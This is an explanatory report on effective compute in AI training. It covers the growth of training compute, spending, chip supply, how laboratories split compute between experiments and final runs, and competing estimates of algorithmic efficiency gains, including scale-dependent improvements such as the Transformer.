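# Effective compute, diminishing returns to research, and the limits of money and resources

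## What is effective compute, and why might its growth slow?

Effective compute measures the total input to training an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It is the amount of calculation that chips perform during training, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Both have grown exponentially since about 2012. Developers have spent more on chips, chips have come to perform more calculations per dollar, and researchers have found ways to reach the same result with fewer calculations. Combining these factors in one quantity lets researchers ask how much each contributes, and what would happen to AI progress if one of them stalled.

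### Compute and training runs

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a training run, the developer's software feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers slightly, many millions of times. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which are called floating-point operations, or FLOP. "Compute" means the number of FLOP, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produces a model.

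OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, gives an early worked example. It estimates the compute used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Running the network forwards on one image took about 0.75 billion additions and as many multiplications, or 1.5 billion operations. Running it backwards took twice as many, which tripled the total. Altogether, training took just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI also made an estimate from the hardware, assuming that two graphics chips ran for five to six days at a third of their peak speed, and got about the same answer. It aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a quantity that later grew by a factor of several hundred thousand.

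Laboratories also use compute for experiments, which produce new methods, and for inference, which means running a trained model. The usual definition of effective compute counts neither. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, separates the final training run from the experimental runs that prepare for it in its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute.

### Algorithmic efficiency

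*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so a method that halves the required compute doubles efficiency. By the paper's figure, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

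Effective compute is the amount of compute an old training method would need to match the capability that a better method reaches. Suppose a developer plots capability against training compute for the old method. A better method shifts the line to the left, so the same amount of compute reaches a higher capability. Epoch AI calculates effective compute by multiplying the actual training compute by this gain in efficiency. OpenAI compared this to inflation, because a FLOP accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, just as a dollar buys different amounts in different years. Effective compute expresses training compute from different years in the FLOP of a single base year.

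The definition has some problems. "Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word, since better training data also lowers the compute requirement and most estimates include it. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes the small model look very efficient only because the compute used to train the large one isn't counted. It cannot take a developer beyond what its best models can already do. The most awkward problem is that the old and new lines may not be parallel, because a method may save more in large training runs than in small ones (a scale-dependent improvement). In that case, no single number describes the efficiency gain, and part of what looks like better algorithms comes from training at larger scale.

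### Three factors that multiply

Training compute is itself a product: the money spent on a run times the compute that each dollar buys. So

effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

The growth factors multiply because the quantities do. A developer who spends twice as much, on chips that do 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, gets three times the compute. If each FLOP is also three times as effective, effective compute grows ninefold.

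Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which makes the contributions easier to compare. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the number of doublings in effective compute is the sum of the doublings in spending, compute per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, or 3.9 doublings, with 2.3 from compute and 1.6 from efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the fivefold rate for leading language models since 2020. Estimates of efficiency growth differ enormously, and threefold is on the cautious side. The table shows how fast effective compute grows when these growth factors shrink.

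| Case | Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Doublings per year | Months to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5× | 3× | 15× | 3.9 | 10 |
| Compute factor halves | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 2.9 | 14 |
| Efficiency factor halves | 5× | 1.5× | 7.5× | 2.9 | 14 |
| Both factors halve | 2.5× | 1.5× | 3.75× | 1.9 | 21 |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 3× | 3× | 1.6 | 25 |

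Halving any growth factor removes exactly one doubling a year. Forecasters sometimes use "growth halves" to mean that each doubling takes twice as long, in which case fivefold growth becomes 2.2-fold rather than 2.5-fold. In the last row, compute is flat but effective compute still triples every year, which is about 40% of the original pace measured in doublings.

That row is also the least reliable, because it assumes that efficiency keeps growing at its old rate while compute stands still. Researchers find new methods partly by running experiments, which take compute, and scale-dependent improvements deliver their full benefit only if training runs keep getting larger. A stall in compute could therefore slow efficiency growth too. The identity would still hold, but one could no longer change one factor without affecting the others.

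### Where the concept came from, 2018 to 2020

The idea took shape at OpenAI in two steps. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go. It had doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012. They thought the trend could well continue for several more years, because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But they also wrote that cost would eventually limit how many chips a developer could use at once, and that physics would limit how efficient each chip could become.

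Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained published image-recognition networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend of computing costs halving every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. They multiplied the 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in what they called effective training compute.

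The early growth amounts to about 22.8 doublings. Algorithms account for 4.6 of these, and chips for about 3 more if they kept to the pace of Moore's law. The remaining 15 or so came from larger budgets and from better ways to use many chips at once. On these numbers, about two thirds of the growth came from the factor that depends most directly on willingness to pay.

The split is uncertain. Hernandez and Brown described their effective-compute estimate as more speculative than the rest of the paper, and they suspected that 25 was too low. Their method measures progress only after a capability exists, so it leaves out the advance that AlexNet itself represented. In machine translation they found a 61-fold efficiency gain in only three years. The result for images was also sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data,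 and stopping there would have cut the 44-fold gain to 30-fold. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency still clearly show improvement, but the size of that improvement depends on the method.

### Why the logarithm matters

Why do researchers plot capability against the logarithm of compute, and not against compute itself? The reason is empirical. Hernandez and Brown cite the finding of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues that the prediction error of language models falls as a power law of training compute, over several orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the error, whether the doubling takes a developer from one unit to two or from a million to two million. On a suitable scale of capability the relation is then roughly a straight line:

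capability = a + b × log(effective compute),

where a and b are constants. The gain in any year is b times the logarithm of that year's growth factor.

Steady improvement therefore needs exponential growth in inputs. If a developer adds the same absolute amount of effective compute every year instead of multiplying it, progress slows even though inputs keep rising. Going from one unit to two is a full doubling, but going from two to three is 0.58 of a doubling, and going from nine to ten is only 0.15.

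The logarithm also reduces the effect of a slowdown on capability gains. When both growth factors in the table halve, effective compute grows by a factor of 3.75 a year instead of 15, but the number of doublings, and with it the yearly gain in capability, falls only by about half. So showing that exponential growth in compute must end doesn't show that AI progress must end. The effect on progress depends on how far the growth factor falls and whether anything else makes up the difference.

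### Two yardsticks for capability

All this assumes a scale on which capability can follow a straight line. Ordinary tests do not provide one, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together, using cases where several models took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying statistical model. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet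 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and there is no maximum. The useful information is in changes to how fast scores rise. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, appeared. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, mainly that developers can train models specifically for them.

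METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always solved a third, always failed a third and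 had mixed results on the rest.

The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, close to the recent pace on METR's chart. But the measures may agree because they share the weakness of relying mainly on tasks a computer can score. METR (2026) put the historical error of its horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

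Naam raises a sharper objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work than the charts suggest. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives this some support, as its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Both measures are good enough to show whether progress on well-defined tasks is speeding up or slowing down, but they are weaker evidence about the judgment that research requires.

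### What pushes progress on and what holds it back

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run would cost about 150 times as much in four years and 525 times as much in five. No company can sustain that growth in spending for long, and eventually no economy can. Developers also have to turn the money into chips, buildings and electricity, which take time to produce.

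Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, stable technical progress has required ever more research effort. If AI is similar, just keeping algorithmic efficiency growing at the same rate takes more researchers and more experiments each year. Progress could slow because of these diminishing returns to research or, separately, because of the logarithm above, which describes how much capability a developer gets from more effective compute.

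The source of the research effort may be new. AI models now do part of the work of improving AI, and their number and quality grow with effective compute, which they help to increase. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. This evidence is important, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful. METR also called its own estimate very uncertain.

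A one-time doubling of pace also falls short of the self-sustaining acceleration that the boldest forecasts require, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any outside growth in people or compute. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee this acceleration. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, it still fails to appear if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI systems' ability to find them, or if the systems lack enough compute to test their ideas.

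## How fast is the computing power behind AI growing?

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI, which updated this estimate in November 2026, bases it on the five models with the most training compute at any given time and gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over five years, fourfold yearly growth would multiply training compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth by about 7,800. The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly. Training runs can outpace the supply only by using a larger share of it, which they can do until they use all of it.

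### Spending and price-performance

The fivefold yearly growth in compute should roughly equal the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in compute per dollar. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and according to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar of chips buys has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2. Counted in doublings, about three quarters of the growth came from spending more and one quarter from better chips.

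The match is less impressive than it looks because the fivefold rate starts in 2020 and the price-performance figure in 2023. Price-performance was also nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average of 1.49 doesn't describe any single year well. Estimates of cost growth vary too. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates 2.4-fold growth a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Multiplied by 1.49, that gives only 3.6-fold growth in compute, which is below Epoch AI's interval. The two recent figures are consistent with fivefold growth, but they don't confirm it independently.

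### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing capacity, meaning everything chipmakers have delivered so far, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The flow, meaning the capacity they sell in a quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip.

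The stock of computing power has grown faster than annual sales because the 2023 surge made each year's sales very large compared with everything sold before. This can't last, because if sales grow at a steady rate, the growth of the stock drifts towards that rate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold capacity equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, so about 13 million of that was sold in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they add 33 million and the stock grows 2.7-fold. Another year at the same rate adds 83 million, and the stock grows 2.6-fold. An annual growth factor of 2.5 is therefore a better guide for forecasts than 3.3, unless sales speed up again.

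They could also slow down. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The totals include chips that owners have since retired, but these matter little while recent sales dominate. Chips that have been sold but not yet installed matter more. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running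 at the end of 2025. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were.

Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs trained models, because memory and communication between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Useful capacity for running models may therefore be growing faster than the chip figures suggest.

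### How a laboratory divides its compute

A laboratory uses only some of its compute to train the models it releases. The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, covers OpenAI in 2024. It started from press reports of investor documents, which gave $3 billion for training compute, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference. The research figure was an accounting charge that spread a larger cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the full cost at $2 billion and total spending on research and development (R&D) compute, which excludes inference, at $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the R&D total. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

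Both numbers in that fraction are uncertain. If OpenAI spread the research charge over four years, R&D compute cost $7 billion and the share falls to about 7%. The cost of the final runs depends heavily on GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion, though both combinations are unlikely.

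Two Chinese developers have since disclosed their spending on R&D compute as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI, with R&D compute budgets of $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. Only MiniMax's figure fits the idea that companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. That figure also depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so the only safe conclusion is that final runs account for a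 minority of the spending.

Denain and Wu also point out that the share of spending differs from the share of FLOP. Chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look at results, so final runs probably account for more than 10% of OpenAI's FLOP. The spending share is still the right one for estimating how much larger the final runs could become, because a chip moved from experiments to a final run would also spend less time idle.

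### How long can training runs outgrow the supply?

Suppose a laboratory uses 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs and wants those runs to keep growing fivefold a year. Shifting the rest of its compute to them would make them at most ten times larger, and the laboratory could do this only once. Longer runs don't avoid this limit, because using the same chips for twice as long takes twice the share of the year's compute.

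If R&D compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the stock, the share of it used for final runs must rise by a factor of 5/3.3, or 1.52, each year. That share would go from 10% to 100% in log 10 / log 1.52, or about 5.5 years. If R&D compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like recent chip sales, the share must double every year and would reach 100% after 3.3 years. The table shows both cases, starting from 100 units of R&D compute, 90 of them for experiments.

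| Year | Share of final runs, R&D compute growing 2.5× | Experimental compute | Share of final runs, R&D compute growing 3.3× | Experimental compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 | 10% | 90 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 | 15% | 280 |
| 2 | 40% | 375 | 23% | 839 |
| 3 | 80% | 313 | 35% | 2,344 |
| 4 | – | – | 53% | 5,609 |
| 5 | – | – | 80% | 7,885 |
| Share reaches 100% | after 3.3 years | 0 | after 5.5 years | 0 |

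In the 2.5-fold case, experimental compute keeps growing for two and a half years despite the reallocation, although more slowly than the total, and then falls to nothing within ten months. By year 3 the laboratory has 313 units for experiments, compared with about 1,400 if it had kept the share for final runs at 10%. No laboratory would shift all its R&D compute to final runs, since it needs experiments to find out what to put into the next one. If it stops when final runs take half, training compute can keep growing fivefold a year for 2.3 years in the 2.5-fold case and 3.9 years in the faster one. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the laboratory's total.

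The answer also depends on how fast training compute grows. With R&D compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the limit arrives after 2.6 years if training compute grows sixfold a year and after 4.9 years if it grows fourfold.

Epoch AI gave a shorter estimate in an essay using mid-2025 figures. It expected that laboratories could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for "another 1-2 years" by devoting a larger share of their compute to training. It also assumed slower growth in a laboratory's total compute, 2.2-fold a year, based on OpenAI's spending. If final runs started at 10% of the total, their share would then be 23% after one year and 52% after two. Epoch AI did not show its calculation, but one to two years roughly fits a limit of between a quarter and a half of total compute. Counted from mid-2025, the period ends between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

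OpenAI's compute has grown much faster than 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. If all of this compute had gone to R&D in constant proportions, final runs could keep growing fivefold a year for about ten years before they used all of it. But OpenAI also uses compute to serve customers, and R&D's share of its compute spending fell from roughly three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. Adjusted for this, its R&D compute grew around threefold in 2025, which is within the table's range. This calculation is crude because it combines spending over a year with capacity at the end of it.

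A laboratory whose compute grows faster than the world's stock takes a larger share of that stock. This second reallocation also has a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a case where they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip supply. More recent estimates suggest that this reallocation is still under way. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

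### Weak evidence after 2024

All these calculations assume that training compute is still growing fivefold a year, which outsiders can no longer check very well. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data after early 2025 on closed models, whose developers keep their workings private. The largest training run it knows of used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. There seem to be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. If the trend had continued, a comparable run in the summer of 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

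The hardware for such a run exists. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If each H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the whole site runs at 30% of peak, it could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This calculation is not evidence that any developer has done such a run.

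GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in training methods. In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of text, and in post-training, the developer refines it, for instance by having it practise on problems. Most language models used to take about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI lacked the time and experimental compute to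 apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. Its total spending on R&D compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by 56. The two figures are compatible because the fivefold trend follows the models with the most compute, which were not always the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more compute than most rivals without clearly beating them. The trend therefore overstates how much extra training compute went into the best models of 2023 to 2025, and better methods must account for more of their improvement than the trend suggests.

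Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and further growth would raise the total again. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name, but there is no public estimate of their training compute, so nobody outside the company can test the prediction.

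## How much do better algorithms and data add?

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow eightfold a year at the bottom of that range and 300-fold at the top. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measure different things. Most of the evidence fits a gain of two- to tenfold a year. But much of that gain seems to depend on compute growing at the same time, and a large part comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

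### Two ways to measure efficiency growth

One way to measure algorithmic progress, which Hernandez and Brown used for image recognition, is to choose a score on a test and track how the least training compute needed to reach it has changed over time. This method requires few assumptions, but each trend line depends on only a handful of models. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to inflate the measured progress, because the trend line includes only the models with the lowest estimates, and those are more likely to be underestimates.

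An inefficient starting model can also make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. In the data behind Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level of capability, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok 3 was inefficient, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. Epoch AI gives a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

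The other approach is to fit a statistical model of compute, release date and capability to many AI models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the equation

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Its authors estimate k from families of models that differ mainly in size, then work out b for every other model and see how fast it rises. A small error in k has a large effect on the result, and their estimate rests on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

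Some versions of this approach also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the best-funded developers also have the best methods, part of their lead is wrongly attributed to compute, so the statistical model overstates the effect of compute and understates the growth of efficiency. These errors are reversed if developers with little compute have the best methods. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of efficiency growth could be as much as nine times slower than the best-known estimate of this kind. Anson Ho, who was first author on that estimate, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI.

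Both approaches have trouble with post-training, because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. Both also rely on benchmarks, which developers can train for.

### The estimates side by side

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. That period predates reasoning models. In February 2026, Ho put current progress at around tenfold a year, counting post-training, but called this a best guess that might change from one day to the next.

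Two other groups trained their own models instead of comparing existing ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new network designs at several scales. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined old and new designs with old and new training data.

| Source | What it covers | Method | Gain per year | Range |
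|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 6× | 2–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, second method | Mostly pre-training | Least compute for a fixed score | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16–60× | 2–200× (80% interval around a best guess of 20×) |
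| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training, recent models | Judgment based on earlier estimates | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Experiments, extrapolated to large scale | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (if one key assumption is off by 25%) |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training, 2019–2025 | Experiments at small scale | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The ranges in the last two rows are narrow because they leave out most of the uncertainty, such as how well results from small experiments apply to large models. The experiments also leave out post-training, where developers have recently made some of their largest gains. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of the gap between twofold and tenfold therefore comes from differences in what researchers count.

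A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to square with the models themselves, as Ho acknowledges. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look that different. A simpler comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gives a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The two used the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a test of general knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

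### Catching up is faster than leading

Scher's estimate is the highest in the table, but unlike the others, it measures how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Forecasts of effective compute require an estimate of frontier progress, which is how much further the leading developers can get with a given amount of compute because their methods have improved.

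Catching up is easier than leading. Once a strong model exists, followers can distil it into smaller ones or use it to generate training data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, used 3% of a larger model's training compute and kept 97% of its performance. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how the leader got there.

Measuring frontier progress directly would require a developer in an earlier year to have trained a far larger model with that year's methods. Nobody did, so researchers estimate the result from smaller models. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a line for each of a dozen levels of capability. The median line gives catch-up progress of 16-fold a year.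 A mean weighted towards the levels he trusted more gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which a commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both, and the mean fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold, so the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter's own forecast of catch-up progress over the following year amounted to about 13-fold, close to Scher's forecast, although they disagreed about the method.

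Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba suggest fast progress. In 2025, Alibaba released a small Qwen3 model about seven and a half months after a much larger Qwen2.5 model. The newer model was more capable and took about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it also generates long reasoning before it answers, so it saves training compute partly by using more inference compute. Prices suggest slower progress. Scher cites research that found the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and he treats this as mild evidence against his own higher figures.

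### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To explain it, they first removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total stayed under 100-fold.

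So where did the rest come from? Their answer is scale-dependent improvements. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which processes a whole passage at once and which nearly all language models have used since about 2018. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They subtracted the part of the prediction error that no model can remove, and plotted the rest against compute. Both designs followed a power law, but the Transformer's error fell faster:

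Transformer error ∝ compute^(−0.093)

LSTM error ∝ compute^(−0.067)

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4. At the small end of the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a lower error level it needed 29 times as much. The researchers extrapolate that it would need 77 times as much at the scale of 2017 training runs.

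The other large gain came from what they call Chinchilla rebalancing. A developer can use extra compute to train a larger network or to train on more data. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues advised using most of it for a larger network. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the network 5.4 times larger and the training data 1.9 times larger. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate, or about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The old advice worked well at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues had tested it, but became more wasteful in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas, assuming that developers followed the advice of the day. They acknowledge that whether developers did so is unknown for many models.

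At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the switch to Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, rebalancing for 3.7-fold, and everything else for 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. Over 11 years, the total works out to 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain, so the two studies differ more on the cause of progress than on its pace.

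The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments ran for three days on eight chips and stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale the conclusion is about. Small errors in the exponents grow over that range. If the gap between the two exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total can be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The researchers also found little earlier work on how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. An earlier version of the paper went up to 10²³ FLOP and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. The total has changed a lot since then, partly because the newer version stops at a smaller scale, and this is a reason to trust the general pattern more than any particular number.

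Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern from separate work. His team tested several improvements on a scaled-down GPT-2. Three that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. He estimates that the Transformer's gain is 10- to 50-fold in large models. But the team did not train models at several scales, and relied partly on the literature to decide which improvements depend on scale.

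### What happens if compute stops growing

If a method's benefit grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise for years without any new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers whose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. These models become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but remain twice as efficient throughout when compared with slightly simpler Transformers.

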